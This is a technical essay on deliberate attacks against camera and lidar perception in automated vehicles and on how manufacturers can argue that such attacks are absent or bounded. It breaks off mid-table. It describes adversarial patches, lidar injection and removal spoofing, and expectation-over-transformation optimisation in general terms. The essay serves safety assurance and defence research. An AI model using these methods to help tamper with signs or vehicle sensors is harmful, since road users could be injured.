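# Deliberate attacks on camera and lidar perception in road traffic: why they are hard to rule out, and how to argue that they are absent or bounded

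## How cameras and lidar see the road, and what an adversarial condition is

Automated vehicles perceive the road mainly through cameras, which record light from the scene, and lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Many also carry radar. Trained neural networks use this data to detect still and moving objects around the vehicle, and the driving software steers and brakes based on the results. Because the sensors take in whatever light reaches them on a public street, a person at the roadside can try to make them fail, for instance with a printed pattern on a sign, a laser or a mirror. A manufacturer that wants to run such a vehicle without a human driver needs to argue that these attacks are absent or bounded, which is hard to do well.

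A stop sign makes a simple first case. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, consider a vehicle approaching an intersection where there is an adversarial patch: a printed pattern that someone has optimised against a model, so that the model misses or misreads whatever the pattern is on or near. The network that looks for traffic signs misses the stop sign, and the vehicle may not stop. The authors, engineers at Bosch, trace this failure along a cause-and-effect chain from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken. With the definitions that ISO (2022) gives, the chain runs like this:

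1. A triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction of the system. Here it is the patch.
2. A functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability, which the triggering condition activates. Here it is the brittleness of the network: a change that leaves the meaning of the scene alone can change the prediction a great deal.
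3. An output insufficiency, which is the wrong output of that one element. The sign is missing from the network's results.
4. Hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which drives on through the intersection.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign requiring a stop for a different sign that also requires one. The output is wrong, but the vehicle still stops. ISO also distinguishes weaknesses that lead to hazardous behaviour on their own from those that do so only in combination with a weakness elsewhere. For example, missing a stop sign may not lead to hazardous behaviour if the vehicle's map records the stop line. Hazardous behaviour, in turn, injures someone only if there is cross traffic or a pedestrian and nobody can bring the situation under control in time.

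The chain also applies without an attacker. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a highway road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the Bosch engineers are applying its vocabulary to a case at or beyond the edge of its scope.

### From an image to a list of objects

A camera image is a grid of numbers, and nothing in the grid marks where a sign ends and a wall begins. The detector is a trained model that turns images or lidar points into a list of objects with their positions. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a paper from aviation, describes the usual steps. The network processes the image once and proposes rectangular boxes, sometimes thousands of them, many covering the same object. Each box comes with an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is the model's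 confidence that the box contains any object, and a set of probabilities for classes such as sign, car and person.

Two filters then cut the boxes down. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates: where two boxes overlap too much, only the one with the higher score survives. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The second filter is a plain cut-off on the score. *AdROD* (2026), which deals with camera detection for driving, uses a limit of 0.4 for the overlap and 0.3 for the score, and describes both as common settings. (It applies the cut-off first, while the runway paper applies it last. For a sign that falls below the cut-off, the order doesn't matter.)

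An attacker can exploit the cut-off to hide an object. Suppose the best box around a stop sign scores 0.85. If the attacker pushes that score and the scores of the neighbouring boxes below the cut-off of 0.3, the sign drops off the list, and software that reads only the list has no trace of it. This is called a hiding attack, and it doesn't require making the sign look like something else. *AdROD* describes the typical method in general terms. The attacker searches for a pattern that lowers the model's confidence in the object while keeping the colours realistic and printable. An appearing attack instead raises the score of a box with no sign in it above the cut-off.

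Fooling an object detector with a pattern is harder than fooling a classifier, a model that gives a whole picture one label, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The pattern has to defeat many boxes at different scales and keep working as distance, viewing angle and lighting change. But detectors' scores are not very trustworthy even without an attack. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the confidence values many detectors use are not probabilities of being right, and that an object can flicker in and out of detection over a short stretch of video when the picture hardly changes.

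Driving requires each detection to be located in three dimensions, which a flat box in an image does not do. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) represents each detection with eleven numbers: three for the centre of the box, three for its size, one for its heading, one for the class, one for the score, and two for its velocity along the ground. In three dimensions too, fixed cut-offs often discard real objects or keep false ones, even without an attack.

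### How lidar measures distance

Lidar gets distance directly. The sensor fires a laser pulse, waits for the echo, and computes

d = c·t / 2

where t is the time between firing and return, c is the speed of light, and the 2 is there because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so every nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres of distance. A return 100 nanoseconds after firing reads as a surface 15 metres away. The sensor repeats this in a great many directions, and the resulting 3D points of one scan form the point cloud, which goes to a detector of its own or to one that also takes in the camera images.

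The sensor measures only one quantity in the formula, the arrival time. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lidar of this basic type therefore cannot distinguish a legitimate echo from any other light that arrives while the receiver is listening. If a pulse from another source arrives 60 nanoseconds after firing, the lidar calculates a distance of 9 metres, whether or not anything is there. Spoofing means feeding a sensor signals that it processes as genuine measurements. It can create an apparent object by adding points where nothing stands (an injection attack), or remove the point on a real object by drowning out the real echo (a removal attack).

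Software later in the pipeline can do little to repair this. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones based on the point cloud alone. Software can still flag as suspicious an object that casts no shadow in the point cloud or jumps about between scans. But as Nonaka and colleagues note, such checks can at best raise an alarm, and they don't recover an echo that the attacker's light has replaced.

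A lidar can resist attacks better if it marks its own light. Some commercial sensors fire pulses in pairs separated by a random interval and accept only pairs with the right interval, but researchers have already defeated this scheme. Nonaka and colleagues add a second random mark, the ratio of the two pulses' strengths. They tested it indoors on a pedestrian target 40 metres away. Under attack, 73% of measurements succeeded with the double mark and none succeeded without it. However, they checked the marks afterwards, on recorded data from two separate scans, so they have not yet shown that a sensor can check them live.

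Patch attacks on cameras and spoofing attacks on lidar cause errors at different stages of perception. The camera records a patch correctly, since the patch is a real object, but the model misinterprets the image. Lidar spoofing corrupts the measurement itself, so even a perfect detector would receive bad data. A better-trained model might therefore help against patches but do little about a lost echo.

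### From the list to the brakes

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Detection is part of seeing. The later stages combine observations over time, decide what to do, and turn the decision into motion.

Real vehicles divide up this work differently. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses one network to fuse camera, lidar and radar data over time, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The network outputs a set of objects, dozens in a typical scene according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. It also outputs embeddings, which are learned strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning. A separate onboard layer checks the planned path before the vehicle follows it. Tesla, Wayve and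 Waabi are developing networks that go from raw sensor data straight to steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that a pure version of this approach does not meet its safety bar.

If an attack hides a stop sign, an engineer can see that the sign is missing from an explicit list of detected objects, but in a network without such a list, the first visible symptom may be the vehicle's path. Gammelli and colleagues argue that these networks still perform the functions of seeing, thinking and acting, even where the boundaries between them blur, so there is no obvious reason to expect networks without the list to be less vulnerable to attack.

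In any design, a sensor error must pass through several stages before it causes a crash. *SoK* (2025), a systematisation of research on sensor attacks, sets out these stages and their conditions for each kind of attack. If a lidar attack removes an object, the object must still be missing after sensor fusion, which in that analysis requires lidar to dominate the other sensors. It must then stay missing with little interruption, at close range and for a moving target, before this leads to a planning error and a collision.

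### What makes a condition adversarial

An adversarial condition is a state of the scene or of the sensor input that someone has arranged in order to make perception fail. Snow can hide a stop sign as thoroughly as any patch, but it is an adverse condition, like fog, dirt or glare, because nobody put it there. If teenagers cover the sign in stickers for fun, the stickers are also merely adverse under this definition, because the teenagers did not intend to make perception fail. The same stickers in the same places are adversarial if someone put them there to make cars miss the sign. The image is identical in both cases, pixel for pixel, so no detector could tell them apart.

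Brittleness, as Abrecht and colleagues describe it, covers both natural changes and targeted attacks. The distinction still matters because a defence built for one can fail against the other. Lidar makers introduced random pulse timing and pulse marking to stop sensors on different cars from accidentally disturbing each other. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* cites earlier research in which none of these measures was enough against a deliberate attacker, and the consequences included undetected pedestrians.

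Adversarial conditions also differ from component faults because they can occur when every part is working as designed. A camera with dead pixels, by contrast, is broken, and a backup camera may solve the problem.

Poisoned training data falls outside the subject altogether. NIST separates poisoning, where the attacker tampers with a model or its data during training, from evasion, where the attacker changes what a finished model receives. Someone at the roadside can do only the second. (There is a hybrid, the backdoor, where the attacker first trains a weakness into the model and later shows it a matching pattern on the street. It still needs access to the training, so it stays out too, as does breaking into the vehicle's computers.)

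The literature uses "adversarial" inconsistently. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that threats have no unified naming. They define an adversarial input as an intentional change that makes a model fail with high confidence. This fits a misread sign better than a spoofed lidar, where the data is wrong before it reaches any model. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, set the goal that a detector be robust against "adversarial conditions specified in the ODD", but the conditions they list are sensor noise, poor light, dust, weather, partial occlusion and similar problems. Attacks come under a separate goal. Someone who read only the first goal could easily conclude that the system had passed a test against attackers.

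### The ODD, the threat model and the assurance case

ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. An ODD might, for example, include city streets in daylight without snow and exclude mountain roads. Abrecht and colleagues stress that any such description has to be coarse, because it can specify weather and road types but not individual pixels. A stop sign with a patch on it, on a dry afternoon in a city the ODD covers, can therefore meet every condition in the description.

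A description of the road does not cover the attacker. The threat model is a separate description of what an attacker knows, can reach and can do. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the perception model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its internals, with grey-box attackers in between. A black-box attacker can still, for example, use a transfer attack, which involves building the pattern against a model they have access to and then using it on the target model.

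Nonaka and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who stands outside the vehicle, can send laser pulses into the lidar at any time and strength, and may know how the defence works, but cannot predict the random values the lidar picks for each shot. Their 73% applies to one kind of attack by this attacker. They say that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses back to it would require additional defences, presumably because relayed pulses can carry the right marks.

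The international standard that Schnitzer and colleagues quote calls an assurance case a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a claim and contains the argument, the evidence and the explicit assumptions. For the stop sign, the claim could be that the vehicle stops wherever a stop sign within its ODD requires it. The evidence would be test drives and detection rates. The case would also depend on the assumption, quite possibly unwritten, that nobody has tampered with the signs. Assurance engineers call the patch a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the claim or a step in the argument for it. The manufacturer has to answer the defeater or accept it as remaining doubt.

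There are two claims a manufacturer could answer with. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and for attacks it helps to split the probability in two:

risk = P(attack) × P(harm given an attack) × severity

The first claim, absence, is that such attacks will not occur where and when the vehicle operates, or will occur so rarely that the first factor makes the whole product negligible. Schnitzer and colleagues make this claim for a driverless regional train. It needs evidence about who would want to carry out such an attack and who could, and detection rates have no bearing on that.

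The second claim is that harm is bounded. It makes no assumption about the first factor and holds that the other two stay small even during an attack, perhaps because a second sensor still detects the pedestrian or because the vehicle is driving slowly enough to stop. This claim needs evidence about the whole vehicle under attack, for a stated threat model, and a detector's score alone is not enough. Under either claim, some residual risk remains after all protective measures, and the manufacturer has to show that it is not unreasonable. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that society finds morally unacceptable in the given context.

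## Why tests on ordinary driving data cannot exclude a deliberate attacker

Most of what a manufacturer knows about its detectors comes from ordinary driving. Engineers record scenes, label the objects in them and count how many the detector misses. A low count is good evidence about ordinary stop signs but weak evidence about a sign that someone has altered until the detector misses it. The test estimates the average miss rate over randomly drawn scenes, and an attacker deliberately searches for exceptions to that average.

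### Average-case and worst-case risk

The quantity that ordinary testing estimates is the average-case risk. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines it for aviation as an expected loss:

average-case risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here f is the model, x is an input such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer for that input. The loss ℓ measures how bad the output f(x) is when the correct answer is y. E is the average over all pairs of x and y, weighted by how often they occur in ordinary operation. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Pai proves that with this loss, the average-case risk of a model that answers yes or no is exactly the probability that the model fails.

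An attacker changes the input before the model receives it, so the formula needs one more step:

worst-case risk = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ in A(x)

A(x) is the set of inputs into which the attacker could turn x, and x′ is one of them. The threat model determines how large this set is. For a patch attack, A(x) contains every image that differs from x only within one patch-sized area. The maximum is the loss on the most damaging input in A(x). With the 0-or-1 loss, the worst-case risk is therefore the share of scenes in which at least one available manipulation works. It can't be lower than the average-case risk, because the attacker can also leave x unchanged.

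The worst-case risk can be much higher than the average-case risk. Suppose a detector finds 9,999 of 10,000 ordinary stop signs, but for every sign, one in a billion printable patterns hides it from the detector. The average-case risk is 0.0001 and the worst-case risk is 1. A tester who sticks random patterns on signs will almost certainly never find one that hides the sign, but an attacker with a copy of a similar model can search for one directly.

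### What 10,000 scenes without a miss prove

Suppose a manufacturer draws 10,000 scenes at random and the detector misses nothing. The true miss rate p is probably not zero. The chance of getting through 10,000 independent scenes without a miss is (1 − p)^10,000, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 10,000

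If the true miss rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one miss. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.)

This bound holds only if the scenes are independent of each other and come from the same distribution that the vehicle will meet later. Pai points out that video breaks the first condition, because successive frames show nearly the same thing. Ten thousand frames might contain only a few dozen different signs. An attacker breaks the second condition by selecting and altering scenes instead of drawing them at random from ordinary traffic. The bound of 3 in 10,000 therefore applies only to scenes like those in the test and does not limit the miss rate in attacked scenes.

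Pai's example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign shows why independence matters. The system checks 12 consecutive images and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the system fails in about 5 of 100,000 approaches. But if an attacker puts a patch on the sign, the patch is there in all 12 images. If it raises the miss rate per image to 90%, the system fails in more than 99.9% of approaches. Using many images therefore gives little protection against a cause of misses that is present in all of them.

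Pai knows that real video frames are not independent, and assumes independence only to set requirements, not to verify them. The method also assumes that no adversarial transformations enter the images during pre-processing, and leaves robustness to future work. This is a reasonable starting point, but a manufacturer who uses the resulting numbers is also assuming that no such transformations occur.

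Abrecht and colleagues describe a related problem with average metrics that exists even without an attacker. If a test set consists mostly of common situations, a good average can hide a serious weakness in rare ones. Collecting more ordinary driving data eventually helps with rare natural situations, but it doesn't help with attacks because it adds no examples of them.

### How a small share of attacks can dominate

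The overall probability of failure combines both kinds of encounter:

P(failure) = (1 − a)·p_ordinary + a·p_attacked

An encounter is one meeting between the vehicle and an object such as a stop sign. The share of encounters that someone has manipulated is *a*. The failure rate is p_ordinary in untouched encounters and p_attacked in manipulated ones.

The table gives the expected failures per million encounters, assuming that attacks succeed 80% of the time. In the middle column, p_ordinary is 3 in 10,000, the upper bound from the test above. The right-hand column is for a much better detector, which fails in one in a million ordinary encounters.

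| Manipulated share a | Failures per million, p_ordinary = 3 in 10,000 | Failures per million, p_ordinary = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 301 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 308 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 380 | 81 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 801 |

Attacks add little to the weaker detector's failures until a reaches roughly 1 in 10,000, but they cause most of the better detector's failures once a passes about 1 in 800,000. So the better a detector gets at ordinary driving, the smaller the value of a at which attacks cause most of its failures. At a = 1 in 1,000, making the detector 300 times better at ordinary driving removes only about a quarter of the failures.

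Nobody knows the value of a. If it is zero, the second term vanishes and no defence is needed, which is the core of the absence claim. But a test can't establish in advance that a is zero. Even if the 10,000 scenes came from public roads and none showed manipulation, the same calculation as before would only put a below 3 in 10,000. At that value, the better detector would fail at about 240 times its ordinary rate.

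The share of driving that involves an attack can also change, unlike the physics of a sensor. It might be near zero while a company runs twenty cars with safety drivers, then rise when the company runs thousands of empty ones, or in the week after someone posts a working pattern online. Records from a large fleet can bound how often attacks caused failures in the past, but a manufacturer that uses them to predict future failures has to assume that the share won't rise.

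### Why nobody can list the possible manipulations

Adding known attacks to the test set cannot exclude a deliberate attacker either. Engineers can print the known patches, photograph them and measure p_attacked directly. This is worth doing because it can reveal a real problem, but a detector that passes has only withstood the attacks that somebody thought of. Testing some members of A(x) gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, since an untried member may do more damage.

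Testers cannot try every input an attacker could create. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, has 256^1,200 possible patterns, a number with 2,890 digits, and that is for a single position of the patch. Many of these patterns look alike to a camera, and a printer can't produce all of them, but no plausible reduction makes the number small enough to test. Point clouds have the same problem, because a false return can appear at any distance in any direction the lidar scans, in combination with any number of others.

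The operational design domain (ODD) doesn't shorten the list either, because it describes scenes in words, not pixels. A manufacturer could add "no manipulated signs" to the ODD, but the vehicle would still have to detect manipulated signs to determine whether it had left the ODD.

Even a complete list of printed patterns would leave out other physical channels, such as lasers and mirrors, and researchers keep finding new ways to use the known channels. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses text-to-image generators to make patterns that look to people like a logo or graffiti but that a sign-recognition model classifies as a traffic sign. The pattern could be on a billboard, the back of a lorry or a T-shirt, so the attacker never has to touch a real sign. A test catalogue that listed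 only stickers on signs would not include this attack.

### How a printed pattern keeps working as the car moves

One might hope that the real world protects the detector. A pattern that fools a model in one photograph could well stop working when the car is two metres closer or the sun comes out. Attackers deal with this through expectation over transformation, which means optimising the pattern for its average effect over many viewing conditions:

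choose δ to maximise E[ ℓ(f(t(x, δ)), y) ]

Here δ is the pattern and t is a viewing condition (a combination of distance, angle and lighting). The expression t(x, δ) is the image a camera would take of scene x, with the pattern in it, under that condition. The average E is over the conditions the attacker expects. In practice, a computer simulates many views, measures how well the pattern works across them, adjusts the pattern and repeats.

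The tester averages over conditions to measure how often the detector works, and the attacker uses the same kind of average to find a pattern that makes it fail in most of them. Ma and colleagues found that their generated images need fewer rounds of this process than patterns built pixel by pixel, so the attack takes less effort to prepare. Most of their attempts succeeded when they tested the images at different distances and angles and in different light.

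Still, physical constraints limit the attacker. Ink has a limited range of colours, and a pattern that must work from every viewpoint is usually weaker from any one of them than a pattern made for that viewpoint. The worst-case risk over all conceivable pixel values therefore somewhat overstates the risk from real stickers.

### What a certificate proves

The one way to make a claim about all patches without trying them is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the output for a given image. The best-known method for patches is PatchCleanser, from 2022, which covers parts of the image with masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to photographs of German traffic signs. Their threat model allows one square patch with any content,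 anywhere on the image, covering at most 2.4% of the pixels.

1. The defender prepares 36 square masks in a grid of six by six. The masks overlap enough that wherever the patch lies, at least one mask hides it completely.
2. The classifier labels the image 36 times, each time with a different mask on it. If all 36 labels agree, that label is the answer.
3. If they disagree, the defender takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the label stays the same every time, it becomes the answer. If no minority label passes this check, the majority label is the answer.
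4. To certify an image, the defender takes a clean copy with a known label and runs the classifier under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. If all 666 labels are correct, the image is certified.

The proof starts with a certified image and any patch that the threat model allows. Some mask M hides the whole patch, so the patched image under M is identical to the clean image under M. The label under M is therefore correct, and it stays correct whatever second mask is added. If all labels in step 2 agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, a wrong minority label can't pass step 3, because adding M as the second mask hides the patch and changes the label to the correct one. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes step 3 because the label under M stays correct with every second mask. If the correct label is in the majority, it is returned because no wrong label passes.

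Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass step 4. For this threat model, the worst-case risk in the formulas above can't exceed 1 minus the certified accuracy. Each certificate covers every allowed patch, so here a random sample of ordinary images does provide information about the risk from an attacker. That information applies only to attacks the threat model allows, but for those it holds however clever the attacker is.

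Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of the signs with a classifier trained in the normal way. Speed limit signs differ by a couple of digits in the middle, and a mask large enough to hide a patch can hide those digits too. When the researchers trained the classifier on masked images, certified accuracy rose to 60.0%. The defended classifier's accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 96.1% to 93.7%.

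They also attacked the improved system with actual patches, and it labelled 85.7% of the images correctly. The two results put the worst-case risk on their 2,000 test images between 14.3%, the share on which those attacks succeeded, and 40.0%, the share without certificates. The lower figure probably understates the risk, since the patches targeted the undefended classifier at random positions and were not designed to defeat the masks.

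Smoothing is the main alternative to masking. The classifier labels many partial views of the image, and the label with the most votes wins. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) explains that most of these views don't contain the patch, so the patch can change only a minority of the votes. If the winning margin is large enough, the patch provably cannot change the result. However, a classifier that works from fragments makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

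### How good the certificates are

The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches a certified accuracy of 62.1% for one square patch covering 2% of the image, and an accuracy of 83.9% on clean images. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same patch size with only one round of masking, which makes the method much faster.

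The higher figure is less certain because its proof has a gap. *CertMask* proves that its masks cover every possible patch position a given number of times, k. When the labels disagree, the method returns a class that appears exactly k times. But the paper doesn't rule out that an attacker could also make a wrong class appear exactly k times, through the masks that leave part of the patch visible. Until someone closes this gap, 62.1% is the safer number for an assurance case.

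All of these figures are for classifiers, not detectors. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that name several objects in an image, but a vehicle also needs to know where the objects are. *DetectorGuard* (2021) still described provable defence of object detectors against even a single patch as an open problem. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) then made considerable progress by cutting the image in two along many lines, running an ordinary detector on each part, and combining the boxes. If some cut separates the patch from enough of the object, the detector can find the object in the part without the patch.

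They tested it on KITTI, a set of images recorded for automated driving, against one patch covering 1% of the image. With the better of their two detectors for this case, they could certify 82.3% of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists when the patch was far from the object. The share fell to 48.9% when the patch was close by. When the patch could lie on the object itself, like a sticker on a stop sign, they could certify only about 10% with either detector. Even these results used a lenient definition of success, which counted a box if it had the right class and covered any part of the object. The certificate also covers only hiding attacks, not appearing attacks.

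### Where the certificates stop

A certificate covers patches up to a fixed size in the image, but on the road that size depends on the patch's distance from the camera. When a car halves its distance to an object, the object's area in the image quadruples, so a poster that fills 1% of the image at 40 metres fills 4% at 20 metres. A proof for patches of up to 2% would stop applying at about 28 metres, just as detection becomes urgent. *ObjectSeeker* runs without knowing the patch size, but certifying its robustness still requires specifying one. Xiang and colleagues write that nobody can certify robustness against an unknown or unbounded attacker.

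Several patches are harder to certify against than one. In a small trial on 200 everyday photographs, Xiang and colleagues allowed two patches, each half the usual size, and could certify only 5.1% of objects when the patches could lie on the objects themselves. The method also needs heavy computation, because its standard setting runs the detector on 120 masked copies of every image. With eight graphics processors, smaller images and fewer cuts, Xiang and colleagues reduced the processing time to 40 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving but takes a lot of hardware for one camera.

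Step 4 also needs a clean image, but on the road the vehicle can't tell whether the image it has just taken already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing masking methods can never certify an image in which a patch has changed the classifier's label. The mask that hides the patch brings back the correct label, so the labels can't all agree. The defence may well recover the correct label, but the vehicle has no proof of it at the time. The paper's own method uses up to four masks at once and can also certify patched images. It does so for 35.1% of ImageNet images, with patches 16 pixels wide.

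These proofs of robustness against patches don't cover attacks that use light or lasers, because they assume the attacker can change only one connected region of pixels. A projector that tints an entire sign, or a laser that dazzles the camera, can change pixels all over the image, and a small mask can't cover them all. Lidar spoofing doesn't involve pixels at all.

### How attackers get past defences

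Most published defences have no certificate. Their inventors tested them against known attacks and found that they worked. Xiang et al. and Saxena et al. both report that such defences regularly fail once an attacker knows how they work and designs a new attack around them. The formulas give reason to expect this, since a test against known attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk.

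No attack within its threat model can break a correct certificate, but an attacker can choose an image that has no certificate. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, studied defences that issue a warning when they find a patch, instead of trying to recover the right label. The best earlier methods left one in four ImageNet images uncertified. When the researchers attacked these images, the vast majority were misclassified without triggering a warning. At least for these defences, uncertified images are therefore often vulnerable.

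In an assurance case, a certified accuracy of, say, 60% does not mean that 60% of attacks will fail, because attackers choose the place as well as the pattern. An attacker who can work out which signs lack a certificate will target one of those. Even the worst-case risk is too optimistic here, because it still averages over ordinary scenes.

The same researchers' own method also takes the classifier's confidence into account and closes nearly all the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy for patches of 2%. They accept that it will raise more warnings on images that nobody has touched. A guard at a checkpoint can take a second look, but a car on a motorway has to respond to the warning within a second or two. If it responds by braking, an attacker might set off warnings on purpose.

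### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorists have argued for something close to the claim that no detector can ever be robust. If that claim were true, there would be little point in waiting for better certificates. Shafahi and colleagues gave the best-known version of the argument in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result. Under certain conditions, as the number of input values grows, the probability approaches 1 that a given input is either already misclassified or within a small distance of an input that is.

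The reason is concentration of measure, which coin flips illustrate. Suppose a model labels a sequence of flips "A" if at most half of them are heads, and "B" otherwise. A typical sequence of 100 flips is about 5 flips away from the dividing line, so an attacker has to change about 5% of the flips. With 10,000 flips the typical distance is about 50, or 0.5%, and with a million flips it is 0.05%. The same problem arises however the sequences are split into two equal halves. Images have millions of values, so if they behaved like coin flips, almost every image would be a tiny change away from a wrong label.

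The theorem requires that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Real photographs are not, since nearly all random combinations of pixels look like static. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) measured the effect behind the theorem on real sets of images and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that robust classifiers exist if the data are packed tightly enough into small regions. This does not contradict the earlier theorems, which apply to data that are spread out, and the paper gives no general method for building such a classifier.

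Those who doubt that vulnerability is inevitable seem to be right about road signs. The theorems also deal with faint changes spread over the whole image, while a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. For patches there is direct evidence against inevitability, because no single patch of the stated size can succeed on any sign that Saxena and colleagues certified. But even if a robust classifier is possible, that does not help a manufacturer defend the one in its cars.

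## Camera experiments with patches, posters and light

Researchers have successfully attacked real cameras by changing the surfaces in front of them, shining light on signs or into the lens, and causing errors in the software that estimates depth from a pair of cameras. Each successful experiment shows that at least one pattern or light makes at least one camera or model fail under some conditions.

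A success rate of 80% often means that the attack succeeded in 80% of the video frames that the researchers recorded, with one camera, against a model whose internals they knew. This is a value of p_attacked for one system, in encounters that the researchers arranged. For a vehicle with another camera and an unknown model, the value could be much lower, or it could be higher, and nobody can tell which from the published rate alone.

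### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known experiment, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, shaped to look like ordinary graffiti. They attacked two sign classifiers that they had built themselves and therefore knew completely. They photographed the sign from many distances and angles, then filmed it from a moving car. Against one classifier, the stickers produced the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 100% of the lab images and 84.8% of the video frames. Against the other, they succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames.

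However, the researchers cropped each image to the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before the classifier received it, whereas a vehicle has to find the sign first. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

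Lu and colleagues argued that the cropping had removed most of the difficulty. A closely cropped and rescaled image of a sign looks much the same whether it was taken from 5 metres or 20, so the pattern hardly has to survive changes of scale. A detector's boxes are also rarely centred exactly on the object, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place in the box each time. They concluded that there was no evidence yet that a physical pattern could fool a detector.

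That conclusion did not hold for long. Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to the YOLO detector, and *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks on vehicle vision (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), describes altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN consistently mistook for other objects. The point about method still holds. Success against a classifier that receives neatly cropped signs is weak evidence about a detector in a car.

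### Patches on the edge of a sign

A sticker in the middle of a sign is easy to notice, because drivers look at the digits or the arrow there. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined their pattern to a narrow band along the sign's edge, covering less than 10% of the image on average. They tested it on four classifiers that label 96.8% to 99.4% of ordinary sign images correctly. In digital tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the best success rate on each classifier was between 80% and 92%.

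For the physical test, they printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four classifiers correctly labelled unaltered prints photographed in the same way. The altered signs fooled the classifier they were made for in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43% to 52%.

The gap between those figures roughly indicates how much an attacker loses by not knowing the model. It may understate the loss, because the researchers printed the patterns that had transferred best in the digital tests.

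The distances were also very short. A print 20 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres fills as much of the image as a 60-centimetre sign at 4.5 metres, a distance at which a car has almost passed the sign. Even within this range, the attacks succeeded less often as the distance grew, which Ji and colleagues attribute partly to the small prints. They cropped the photographs before classifying them, so the objection that Lu and colleagues raised in 2017 also applies here.

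We also don't know whether drivers would notice the edge patches. Ji and colleagues used standard formulas to measure how similar the altered images were to the originals, and left tests with people for future work.

### Posters that detectors mistake for signs

The appearing attack by Ma and colleagues, which uses image generators to make a false sign that resembles a logo or street art, avoids several of these weaknesses. It targets detectors, which have to find the sign in a full street scene. The researchers printed 60-centimetre posters, about the size of a real sign, and filmed them outdoors at distances from 30 metres down to zero and from several angles. Their camera had the same focal length and resolution as those in Baidu's Apollo, an industrial driving system. They made the posters with full knowledge of one detector, YOLO v5, and counted the share of frames in which it reported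 the false sign:

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
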